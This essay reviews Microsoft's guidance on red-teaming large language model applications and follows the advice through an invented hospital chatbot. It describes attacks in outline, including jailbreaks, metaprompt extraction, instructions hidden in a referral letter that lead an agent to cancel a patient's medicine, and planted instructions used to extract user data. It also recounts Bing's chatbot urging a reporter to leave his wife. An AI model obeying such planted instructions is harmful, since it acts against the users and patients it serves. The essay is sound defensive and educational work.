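# Microsoft's Guide to Planning Red Teaming for Large Language Models

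## Microsoft's responsible AI rules and the origin of the guide

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* is a guide on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site, for customers who build applications on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Red teaming means probing an AI system, as an attacker or as an ordinary user, to find harmful behaviour. Most of the guide's roughly 1,500 words cover planning: whom to recruit as testers, which parts of the product to test, how to test them and what to record. A few lines cover the testing itself and the report that follows each round.

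Microsoft presents the guide modestly, offering "some potential strategies" in the first sentence and warning in a closing note that the recommendations may be insufficient in some scenarios and are not legal advice. But behind the guide are company rules that Microsoft's own engineers must follow, and knowing those rules makes the guide easier to judge.

### Red teaming and Azure OpenAI

The term "red teaming" came to AI from computer security. Microsoft explains in the guide that it originally meant systematic adversarial attacks that test a system for vulnerabilities. For instance, a company might pay people to break into its own network, then fix the weaknesses they used. With the rise of language models, the term has expanded to cover many kinds of probing, testing and attacking.

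The stretch makes sense because breaking into a network takes an intruder, but a language model can produce hate speech, sexual content or text that glorifies violence for a user who never asked for it. A team made up only of attackers would miss these harms. Microsoft calls them "responsible AI" (RAI) harms, and they are the guide's main subject. The guide also covers security, and one of the tasks it suggests for specialists is to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

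Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, a companion page to the guide, describes four layers at which a developer can reduce harm. The first is the base model, which its developer has already trained towards acceptable behaviour, partly by reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers). The second is the safety system around the model, chiefly filters that block harmful content. Microsoft used to call these "content filters" and now calls them "Guardrails". The Azure OpenAI customer builds the other two layers. In the application layer, the customer designs the interface and writes the metaprompt, the standing instructions that the application gives the model. The last layer, which Microsoft calls "positioning", is what the customer tells people about the system's abilities and limits.

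Microsoft has red-teamed the service itself, but it says customers should also test their own applications because each has its own context. In its example of a system that summarizes text, an inaccurate summary of a doctor's notes can do more harm than an inaccurate summary of an online article. Both products could use the same model and filters, and no amount of testing by Microsoft would show whether the medical one is safe to use. Microsoft therefore treats the testing as a shared responsibility.

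### The Responsible AI Standard of 2022

The rules for Microsoft's own teams are in the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) released the second version to the public that June, as a 27-page document without the internal links, references and examples. According to the preface, the company wanted the standard because the law had not caught up with AI and product teams needed concrete guidance on what Microsoft's six AI principles meant for their work. The six principles, which the company still lists in *Principles and approach*, are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

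Microsoft (2022) announced the Standard on 21 June and described how it puts its principles into practice. The principles break down into 17 goals, and most goals break down into requirements, which are steps that a team must take. Some requirements come with recommended tools and practices.

The first goal under accountability is typical of Microsoft's rules. It requires an Impact Assessment for every AI system, which is a written account of how the system may affect people, organizations and society. The team completes it early, typically while defining the product's purpose, and must get approval from named reviewers before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. If the assessment shows that the system is what Microsoft calls a Sensitive Use, the team also reports it to the company's Office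 of Responsible AI. Microsoft (2022) also published the assessment template.

Several goals also require teams to set "Responsible Release Criteria", which are written targets that they test the system against. For the goal on quality of service, the team chooses a metric and documents any minimum level that the system must reach for every demographic group, along with the largest difference between groups that the team will accept. Missing a target does not automatically stop a release. A team that misses a target for human oversight consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the shortfall until it can fix it, while a team that misses one for reliability and safety has to reconsider what the system is for.

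These rules work best for systems whose errors can be counted. The examples left in the public text are speech recognition with background noise and facial recognition at different image resolutions, and much of the discussion is about error rates, false positives and false negatives. The rules are harder to apply to a chatbot that will write about almost anything, because nobody can list its bad answers in advance.

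The 27-page Standard mentions red teaming in one sentence, Recommendation F3.4.2: "Use red teaming exercises to evaluate these risks involving identified ..." The risks are outputs that stereotype, demean or erase such groups. The sentence appears under "Tools and practices", next to a suggestion to try a testing tool called CheckList. Because red teaming is only recommended, a team could, going by the published text, meet every requirement of the Standard without doing any.

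That sentence brings red teaming into the Standard under the fairness goal on stereotyping. The other two fairness goals, on quality of service and on the allocation of resources and opportunities, require release criteria with measurable targets, while this one requires the team to make an evaluation plan, carry it out, rework the design and document the results. In another recommendation under the same goal, Microsoft acknowledges that methods for mitigating these harms are less advanced than those for the other two kinds. Builders of generative products have largely lacked measurable targets ever since. Red teaming does not appear in the parts of the Standard where a security engineer would look first. The security goal is a single line that refers teams to Microsoft's separate Security Policy. For predictable failures, the Standard recommends Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which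 engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

The 2022 Standard came out about five months before ChatGPT, and Microsoft has added to it since. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) dates a first version of the Standard to 2019 and says that in 2023 the company formalized a set of generative AI requirements based on the 2022 text. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on newer topics such as persistent memory and increasingly autonomous agents. The 2023 requirements are internal, and the report does not quote them. They may well require Microsoft's teams to red-team generative products, but the 2022 Standard is not evidence that they do.

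### How the Standard reaches customers

The guide does not name the Standard, but it links to the overview of responsible AI practices, where Microsoft writes that its recommendations to customers are "grounded in" the Standard. Microsoft sums up much of the Standard as a pattern of identifying, measuring and mitigating potential harms, and planning how to operate the system. It arranges its advice to customers in four matching stages, which it says correspond closely to the functions in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

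In the first stage, Identify, the customer works out which harms are plausible for the chosen model and use, ranks them by frequency and severity, and red-teams the system, starting with the highest-ranked harms. In Measure, the customer runs a defined set of inputs and scores the outputs, which Microsoft treats as separate from red teaming. In Mitigate, the customer works through the four layers, from the choice of model to the user documentation. Operate covers phased release, an incident response plan and a way to roll the system back. Red teaming belongs mainly to Identify, but Microsoft also suggests using it in Mitigate to see how harms differ between versions of a model.

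The overview and the guide differ slightly on the order of work. In the overview, the red team starts with a ranked list of harms and works down from the top. In the guide, testers start without a list, and the list comes from what they find. Both lists grow as new harms appear, but a customer who follows only the overview may spend the first round confirming what the team had already thought of. For a new product, the guide's order looks like the better way to start.

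Microsoft's advice to customers weakens or omits more of the Standard's requirements. Some of that is inevitable, because Microsoft can give orders to its own engineers but can only advise other people's. The rollback plan that its own teams must document becomes a recommendation, and the Impact Assessment, compulsory inside the company, becomes something that customers should "consider using". Microsoft leaves out the release criteria altogether. In the overview, it advises customers to define metrics, score the outputs and repeat the measurements, but not to decide in advance what result would be too bad to ship. This omission matters because a red team's report arrives when a launch is near and everyone wants it to go ahead. A threshold that the team agreed on months earlier would make bad results harder to dismiss.

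### Dating the guide

The guide's exact publication date is uncertain, but Microsoft was pointing readers to it by August 2023. At that time, the company also cited its testing of the new Bing as an example of red teaming. The new Bing was the version of Microsoft's search engine that gained a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, in February 2023.

The example was an awkward one, because Microsoft had tested the chatbot and outsiders still found embarrassing failures within days. Little more than a week after the launch, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a long conversation in which the chatbot professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users posted hostile exchanges, and Microsoft soon capped the length of conversations. The testing may still have been useful, since the public never saw whatever harms the testers caught and removed, but the failures suggest that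 testers can miss what happens when somebody keeps a conversation going for far longer than the designers expected.

Microsoft has edited the guide since then. The wording quoted here is from the 6 December 2025 version, which calls the service "Azure OpenAI in Microsoft Foundry Models", a name Microsoft was not using in August 2023. It is harder to tell how much else has changed. Some of the surrounding material is out of date. In April 2026, the overview used the new name for the filters but still gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 as its example of two models with different risks.

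### The revised Standard of 2026

Microsoft has rewritten the Standard. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, reported on 2 September that the company had published its third annual report on its AI governance. In that report, Microsoft says the "re-engineered" Standard was developed by more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, who could draw on an analysis of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

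The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, the Standard's first, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses for its own staff, on its websites or in its products. The requirements for developers now distinguish between models, platform services and applications. Core requirements apply at each layer, and the first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most capable models, emotionally sensitive conversations, or agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with access to tools and data). These can change as capabilities and risks change, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Responsible AI in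 2026* (2026). The web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that the Standard has absorbed some formerly separate policies and now aligns more closely with the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software. The 2022 version covered security in one line and a reference elsewhere.

It is unclear whether red teaming has changed from a recommendation to a requirement under the new Standard. Microsoft describes the new Standard at length in the transparency report but doesn't reproduce it, and no public copy has been found. In November 2026, the company's page on its principles still directed readers to "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" with no version number.

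The transparency report often describes red teaming as something Microsoft does, but without quoting a rule that requires it. The company has a central AI Red Team for novel and high-impact systems. The developers of Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, ran their own red-teaming exercises to probe unusual cases. Microsoft also uses red teaming to learn which risks matter, alongside customer feedback, incident response and outside research. The technique Microsoft says it has built into the Standard is threat modelling for agents. This is a structured way of working out how an agent could go wrong, for example by misusing a tool or gaining permissions it should not have.

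The news for customers is mostly about tools. Microsoft names an AI Red Teaming Agent, which speeds up the search for risks, and RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can rerun whenever the system changes. The December 2025 text of the guide doesn't cover agents or RAMPART, which came out in May 2026. In the guide's method, people try prompts by hand and record what they find in a shared spreadsheet.

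## Choosing the testers and what they test

Manual red teaming finds only what the testers think of trying, so Microsoft begins its planning advice with recruitment. It advises customers to choose testers with a mix of experience, demographics and expertise that suits the product. For example, medical experts can help identify the risks of a chatbot for health care providers.

The guide gives that example in one sentence. The longer version here is invented, including the names. A hospital group is building Wardline, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about drugs and summarizes patients' notes, and has recruited six testers.

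| Tester | Background | What they look for | Layer they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | Hospital pharmacist | Unsafe doses, missed drug interactions | Base model, then application |
| Joe Adeyemi | Emergency doctor | Misleading summaries of notes | Application |
| Carol Pruitt | Nurse with no part in building Wardline | Anything that goes wrong in ordinary use | Application |
| Viktor Lindqvist | Security engineer | Jailbreaks, leaks of the metaprompt or of patient data | Base model and application |
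| Fatima Rahman | Sociologist of health care | Worse answers about some groups of patients | Base model and application |
| Ben Tully | Machine learning engineer | Gaps in the filters, differences between versions | Base model and application, before and after mitigations |

Microsoft lists AI, social sciences and security as examples of useful disciplines and recommends assigning specialists to test for the harms they know. Security specialists can look for jailbreaks, try to extract the metaprompt and ask for content related to cyberattacks. Once the application has an interface, the customer can also assign people to particular features so that the team covers the whole application. For example, Adeyemi might take the summary screen and Marsh the drug search.

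Microsoft lets the customer decide whether testers should swap assignments between rounds. Swapping brings a fresh view of each harm and keeps testers inventive, but they need time to learn the new assignment. Some swaps are more useful than others. If Adeyemi took over drug doses from Marsh, he might type the abbreviations and half-remembered names that doctors use in a hurry, which a pharmacist wouldn't. But if Pruitt took over from Lindqvist, she would spend most of the round learning how jailbreaks work.

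The guide also recommends giving testers clear written instructions. These could cover the purpose of the round, the features under test and how to reach them, the kinds of problem to look for, and any special focus for the tester. They could also say how long to spend, how to record results and whom to contact with questions. Pruitt's instructions might be to use Wardline for two hours as she would on a shift, with made-up patients, and to note any answer that would have worried her.

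### Evidence for a mixed team

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) suggests what can happen when everyone has the same training. The researchers interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of red-teaming prompts, all with a background in computer science. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts, and 19 worked with single messages instead of longer conversations. The researchers concluded that this way of thinking about risk overlooks who the user is and where the system is used. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and people testing a finished product might behave differently. Still, a hospital that had only its software engineers test Wardline would risk overlooking the same things.

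Demographics matter partly because people disagree about what is offensive. *STAR* (2024) cites several studies in which race, gender and region influenced such judgments. In earlier red-teaming studies, most testers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. A team like that could fail to record a demeaning answer because no one on it found the answer offensive. This evidence shows that judgments differ, but it doesn't show how many more harms a mixed team would find.

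The evidence on medical expertise is more concrete. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested several versions of ChatGPT on real clinical cases, and six medically trained reviewers assessed the answers. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. Those models are now old, so the percentage is a poor guide to a current product. The more useful result for Wardline is that newer models gave inappropriate answers in 21.5% of the cases that GPT-3.5 had handled appropriately. An upgrade can make a chatbot worse on a particular question, and it takes someone with medical training to notice.

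### Ordinary users and attackers

In the guide, Microsoft calls testers with an adversarial mindset and security experience "essential" for understanding security risks. It also wants ordinary users who had no part in developing the application. Lindqvist is Wardline's adversarial tester, and Pruitt is its ordinary user.

Pruitt looks less useful in light of Microsoft's later *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Microsoft wrote that no incident-level event in 2024 came from a malfunction or from benign use, and that every incident involved people trying to bypass security measures or misuse the product. Based on that record, a hospital short of money might hire a second security engineer instead of using the nurse as a tester.

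But a harm becomes an incident only after somebody notices and reports it. The detection channels Microsoft describes include automated detection, employee reports and a portal for security researchers. These are probably better at catching an attacker than a plausible wrong answer. If Wardline leaves an allergy out of a summary, the doctor who reads it may never find out. The statement also covers Microsoft's products and services, not hospital chatbots. And if benign failures were rare in 2024 because testers caught them before release, that is a reason to keep recruiting benign testers.

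Microsoft's own red team tests for harm from benign use. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. In one test, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender, and ran each prompt 50 times to see which gender the model gave each role. In another, they posed as distressed chatbot users, including one who had lost a loved one.

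The developers of Copilot Health also worried about users who leave out important information. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives the example of a person who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. A security engineer would have no particular reason to think of the flight.

### Which layers to test

Microsoft recommends testing both the base model and the application. Testers usually access the base model, with Microsoft's safety system in place, through an API. They test the application through its user interface, using the same one that real users will have as far as possible. Microsoft suggests testing before and after mitigations are in place. A customer can begin with the base model to learn what harms to expect and plan mitigations.

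Suppose that Marsh asks the base model how much paracetamol to give a child with a fever, and it answers with an adult dose. The developers add a line to the metaprompt telling Wardline to ask for the child's weight, and when Marsh repeats the question, it does. She then tests the real interface and finds an error that testing the base model would not have revealed. Wardline takes the weight from the patient's record, which is in pounds, but reads it as kilograms. For a child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, the right dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram is 300 milligrams, but Wardline recommends 660.

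Filters can also block too much. Tully may find that a self-harm filter blocks a doctor's question about the toxic dose of a sleeping pill. Blocking that question might be right on a public website, but it is a fault in an emergency department.

For most customers, testing "before mitigations" means before their own mitigations. The guide describes the base model "with its safety system in place", and Microsoft lets only approved customers fully configure the content filters. Wardline's team can therefore compare versions with and without its metaprompt, but it probably can't see what the model does without filters. Microsoft can test its own models unfiltered. For the image generator MAI-Image-1, it first tested the raw model, which produced some harmful images. It then switched on filters for prompts and images, and added more detectors after reviewing a small number of doubtful cases.

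### How Microsoft tests its own products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Only 24% of those products were models, and the rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Microsoft counted 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

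The team relies heavily on automated tools, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using them to replace people. A language model can judge whether a response contains hate speech but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity. In several operations, the team called in specialists to assess content that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate. A practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organizations run red teams, said that experts have to write the first examples before an automated tool can work in a new field.

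Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend attacking whole systems. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, which let the team extract private user data. In another case, the weakness was in an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, not in the AI model. Testers who only sent prompts to the base model would have missed both problems.

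The AI Red Team works independently of the teams that build the products. It looks for risks, and the product teams fix them and also test their own work. Independent testing is reserved for the highest-risk systems. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, so the AI Red Team probably didn't test most of them.

Microsoft's guide calls for independence from the product only among ordinary users. The specialists and whoever runs the exercise may belong to the team whose launch depends on the result. A customer could easily correct this. For example, the hospital's patient-safety office could run the Wardline exercise and give the findings to the developers. Even then, everyone would have the same employer. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft Research, point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*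 that employees may be unable to refuse red-teaming work or raise concerns publicly.

The guide does not mention outside testers, but in the year to mid-2026 Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance on 27 July and calls external expertise "essential" in many cases. Through the alliance, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, including $25,000 to the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU, 2026). The labs are free to pursue their own research, so any direct testing will fall mainly to the other half of the alliance, a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical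 fields.

### Team size, hours and well-being

The guide doesn't recommend a team size or a number of hours. It tells customers to consider how much time each tester should spend, and adds that benign scenarios may need less time than adversarial ones. There may be no good general figure. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises into size categories that range from fewer than 100 testers to 1,000 or more. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of past exercises, reports that resources affect what a team finds. Crowdsourced testers worked to fixed limits and had only API access, while experts had more freedom. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated Copilot Health, along with members of the public. Wardline has three clinicians, and the guide would not help its managers decide whether that is enough.

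A more serious gap is that Microsoft suggests nothing to support the testers who have to produce disturbing examples. Its only suggestion about such examples is to put a content warning on reports that contain them, which helps the readers.

Writing harmful prompts can be worse for testers than reading them. To find out whether a chatbot would help a stalker, a tester has to think up what a stalker would ask. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor" and argues that employers should treat the risk as a workplace safety issue. It cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers.

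It is uncertain how common such symptoms are. Pendse and colleagues base their argument partly on research on content moderators and other professions, and they acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, another AI developer, felt positively about the work. Gillespie and colleagues say little empirical research exists on the psychological effects. The precautions they list are easy enough to take anyway: warnings about sensitive content, the right to opt out, breaks, and a choice of topics. They also caution organizers against assuming that testers are fine because nobody used the on-call therapist.

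Microsoft knows about the problem. Gillespie and colleagues quote the phrase "mentally taxing" from a 2023 Microsoft Learn page, *Introduction to red teaming large language models*, which was apparently an earlier version of the guide, but the phrase isn't in the December 2025 text. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the company's own red teams need procedures that let people step away and resources to support their mental health. Customers' testers need the same. Pruitt may have nursed patients who tried to kill themselves, so the written instructions should include a line telling her, before she starts, whether her round covers self-harm and that she can say no.

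### Agents that use tools

When the system is an agent, testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Suppose a later version of Wardline can order and cancel medicines. Lindqvist hides a sentence in a referral letter telling the chatbot to cancel the patient's blood thinner, and Adeyemi asks for a summary of the letter. The summary on his screen is accurate, but Wardline has cancelled the drug. Testers also have to be careful with Microsoft's advice to use the production interface, because a successful attack there could cancel a real patient's medicine. Wardline's team would need a copy of the system with fictitious patients.

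Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teams concentrate too much on flaws in models and neglect how models, users and their surroundings affect one another. They want technical staff, policy experts, ethicists and domain specialists to ask questions about a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. They base their argument on the history of red teaming in the military and computer security, not on a trial of the method, and seven stages would be a lot for a small customer. But some of the early questions take very little effort to ask. Before anyone built the new Wardline, a pharmacist could have asked whether a chatbot should be able to cancel a prescription.

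Microsoft's newer work on agents goes well beyond the guide. Its threat modelling covers misused tools, excess permissions, false information planted in an agent's memory, and interference between agents. Microsoft also offers customers ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns written rules for an agent into repeatable tests. Its evaluation tools for customers check whether an agent chose the right tool and used it accurately.

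Limiting what an agent can do provides some of the protection. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, has only the permissions of the person using it, and that person must approve any action that sends or changes content unless the original instructions allowed it. A similar rule in Wardline would require Adeyemi to confirm every cancelled prescription, and Lindqvist would then try to find a way round the confirmation.

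## Rounds of testing, records and reports

Once the testers have their instructions, Microsoft recommends starting with a round of open-ended testing, in which they look for and record anything problematic without working from a list of harms. This can uncover risks that the developers hadn't thought of. The organizers then turn the findings into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, and give it to the testers as a guideline for later rounds.

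In those later rounds, called guided red teaming, testers check whether the known harms still occur and whether the mitigations work, and they add any new harms they find to the list. The customer decides which harms to prioritize in the next round, based on factors such as their severity and the contexts where they are more likely to appear. A new harm can change what the team fixes or measures first.

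In the first round on Wardline, the invented hospital chatbot, Adeyemi might paste in eight pages of notes and get a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. The organizers add "omission" to the list, define it as leaving out a fact that could change the patient's treatment, and attach his summary as an example. In the second round, the testers look for omissions, and Marsh finds that Wardline also drops the date on which a patient should stop taking steroids. Rahman notices that the summaries describe patients who need an interpreter as "difficult" when the notes don't. This is a new harm, so the organizers give it its own entry. Omissions stay at the top of the list because one could kill a patient and because long notes are routine in an emergency department.

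Without the definition, Adeyemi might report every missing detail while Pruitt reported only the dangerous ones, and nobody could tell whether the second round went better than the first. Some harms are harder to define than omissions. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the risks they covered. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech.

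The list will probably keep growing. After a year of red teaming deployed systems, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its own list of the ways agents fail.

### Exploring first or ranking first

By contrast, the ranked list that Microsoft recommends in its overview comes before any testing. The ranking is partly guesswork because it depends in part on how often each harm occurs, which nobody has measured yet. The list also omits any harm that nobody imagined. Wardline's developers would surely have ranked wrong doses near the top, but they might never have thought to include the word "difficult".

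Open-ended testing has the opposite weakness. Testers with little time tend to focus on areas where harmful answers are easy to get, so a serious harm that takes an afternoon to set up could go untested. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise in which testers kept returning to the same area of risk instead of exploring others. They also warn that vague instructions can make an exercise less useful for finding the risks that matter in real use.

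A customer can combine the two. The hospital could write its impact assessment first but keep it from most of the testers until the open-ended round is over. In the second round, it would assign testers any harms in the assessment that nobody had tested. It would also add to the assessment any harms that only the testers had found. Wrong doses are too dangerous to risk missing, so Marsh could test for those from the first day while the others explored. This would duplicate some work in the first round, but that seems minor compared with missing a harm.

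### The shared spreadsheet

For each example, Microsoft suggests recording the date, the input, a description or screenshot of the output, any other notes and, if available, a unique identifier that lets developers reproduce the output. The company advises customers to decide which details are optional, since too many fields would overwhelm people. A shared Excel spreadsheet is often the simplest place to keep the records, and it lets testers borrow ideas from one another and avoid duplicates. In an open-ended round, though, testers who read the same examples may start thinking alike, so Wardline's organizers could wait until everyone has finished a first session before sharing the sheet.

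Two more columns would help, one for the version of the model and metaprompt and one for the number of attempts. A screenshot from last month is of little use if nobody knows which version the tester was using. The number of attempts matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Marsh might ask about a dose ten times and get one dangerous answer. If she records only that answer, a developer who tries the prompt once and gets a safe reply may decide that the problem has gone away.

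During testing, the organizers stay on "active standby", helping with instructions and access, watching the spreadsheet and sending reminders. This matters most for testers with other jobs, since a broken login could take up the only hour Adeyemi has free that week.

After each round, the organizers send the main stakeholders a short report that lists the top issues, links to the raw data, outlines the plan for the coming rounds, acknowledges the testers, and adds any other relevant information. Microsoft also wants the organizers to name the endpoints, or points of access to the system, that they tested. If the tests weren't run on the production version, the customer should consider repeating them there.

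### Finding a harm and measuring it

Microsoft also asks for a clear statement in the report that red teaming exposes harms but doesn't replace systematic measurement. Readers should not take the examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

Suppose Lindqvist makes 200 hostile attempts to get unsafe drug advice out of Wardline, and 40 succeed. The hospital also takes a random sample of 2,000 questions that clinicians asked during a pilot and runs them through the same version, and pharmacists find six unsafe answers. The rate of unsafe answers is 20% for the hostile attempts and 0.3% for the clinicians' questions. A manager who took 20% as the share of all answers that are unsafe would overstate the problem by a factor of nearly 70.

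Lindqvist's success rate depends as much on how he chose his prompts as on Wardline. He chose prompts he expected to work, and when one did, he tried variations on it. Perhaps 35 of his 40 successes used the same trick, and a single fix would stop all 35. If he had moved on after the first success, his rate would have been much lower with the same chatbot. The 40 examples prove that the safeguards can fail and help the developers understand how.

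A real attacker's chance of success is also not 20%, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The 0.3% rate is a better guide to ordinary use. If clinicians ask Wardline 10,000 questions a week, the hospital should expect about 30 unsafe answers. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six unsafe answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%, or roughly 11 to 65 unsafe answers a week. The rate could also be much higher for some patients. If only 40 of the 2,000 questions were about children and all six unsafe answers were among them, the rate for those questions would be 15%.

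The random sample reveals almost nothing about attackers, since few clinicians attack their own hospital's chatbot. It can also miss rare harms. Even if the pharmacists had found no unsafe answers in 2,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 15 a week. Neither percentage reflects severity, although one fatal dose matters more than 40 rude replies.

The measurement Microsoft describes in its overview falls between these two tests, because the customer chooses varied inputs that are "likely to produce" each harm. The company recommends starting by hand with a small set, repeating the checks until the harm no longer appears, and then automating them. This is a good way to compare two versions of Wardline, because both get the same inputs. But those inputs are still chosen to produce harm, so the resulting rate would probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. A small set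 can also miss a harm, because no failures in 50 random inputs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%. To learn how often clinicians get unsafe answers, the hospital needs a sample of the questions they ask, and the overview doesn't include a step for collecting one.

### What the report leaves out

Microsoft's caution about examples addresses only one of the problems with red-teaming reports. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, and research papers on red teaming. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a team should report. Developers published specific harmful examples in only three of the six cases, and none disclosed the full cost. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but no developer decided to withhold its model as a result.

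The researchers relied on public information, so the companies may have done more in private. They see value in red teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object that a company can present red teaming as an assurance of safety without saying what it found or fixed, which they say verges on "security theater".

Other researchers have proposed a bank of questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Microsoft's guide covers the questions about planning better than those about results.

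| Question | Covered in Microsoft's guide? |
|---|---|
| What is the team testing? | Partly: the report names the endpoints, but the guide doesn't ask for the model version |
| Who is on the team, and why? | Yes, in the advice on recruitment |
| What instructions and access do testers have? | Yes |
| What would count as success? | No |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No |
| Who will see the results? | Partly: "key stakeholders" |
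| What time, money and expertise did the exercise use? | No: the guide covers testers' time only in planning |
| Who is responsible for the fixes? | No |
| How will the team check that the fixes work? | Yes: repeat the tests with and without mitigations, and measure |

Feffer and colleagues also say that a report should at least cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the mitigations that followed, and any other evaluations of the system. The guide lists none of these, although its "any other relevant information" could cover all four. They differ partly because the researchers want reports that outsiders can use, while Microsoft is describing a short update for people who may already know the budget. Even so, those people will want to know about mitigations. A hospital executive who reads that Wardline left out an allergy, for example, will want to know who is fixing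 it.

The guide also has no rule for when to stop testing. Its report always previews the next round, and a customer could keep testing indefinitely or, more likely, stop on the launch date. The question bank's questions about success and acceptable risk could form the basis of a stopping rule. For instance, the hospital's patient-safety office could decide before the first round that testing will end when two rounds in a row have found no new severe harm and the measured rate of unsafe doses is below a fixed limit. Any change to the model, the metaprompt or Wardline's tools would restart testing.

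### PyRIT and the AI Red Teaming Agent

Testing by hand is slow, and Microsoft has automated some of it. In February 2024, its AI Red Team released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source toolkit that programmers can use to send attacks to an AI system and score the replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* lists PyRIT's strengths as automated testing, long adversarial conversations and record-keeping. The weaknesses it identifies include tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over a long task.

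In April 2025, Microsoft put PyRIT into a product for Azure customers. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes how the product sends harmful requests to a model or application, some plain and others reworded or encoded to get past the safeguards. A language model judges the replies. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Microsoft suggests using the resulting scorecard to help decide whether a system is ready for release.

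At first, the agent looked only for harmful content in replies to single messages. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the July 2025 version worked only with text and covered four categories: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. By default, it generated ten prompts for each category. Customers could add their own prompts, but each had to fit one of those categories.

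Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* listed ten categories by December 2025. The new ones for both models and agents were copyrighted material, insecure code and unfounded guesses about a person's attributes. Prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data and failure to keep to the assigned task were added for agents only. The Red Teaming Agent could also spread an attack over several messages or hide it in material that the tested system retrieves. By May 2026, customers could schedule regular runs after release, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*.

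Even the longer list has no category for medical accuracy, so Wardline could get a perfect score on an automated scan while still confusing pounds with kilograms.

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested a sample shopping application that answers questions about a fictional outdoor store's products. The attack success rate was 0% when the application used GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% with Hermes 3 3B. The differences don't reflect the models alone, because GPT-4o mini ran on Azure OpenAI, where a content filter stopped many of the attacks, while the other two ran locally through a program called Ollama.

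The 12.5% comes from seven successes in 56 attacks, and five of those successes were on self-harm. One of the seven is debatable. When asked how to make a gun, the chatbot recommended a GPS navigator and added that it was not suitable for making one. The judging model counted this as a success, though Fox concedes that the reply doesn't exactly explain how to build a gun. Without that success, the rate would be 10.7%. Fox would run a much more comprehensive scan before putting a new model into production.

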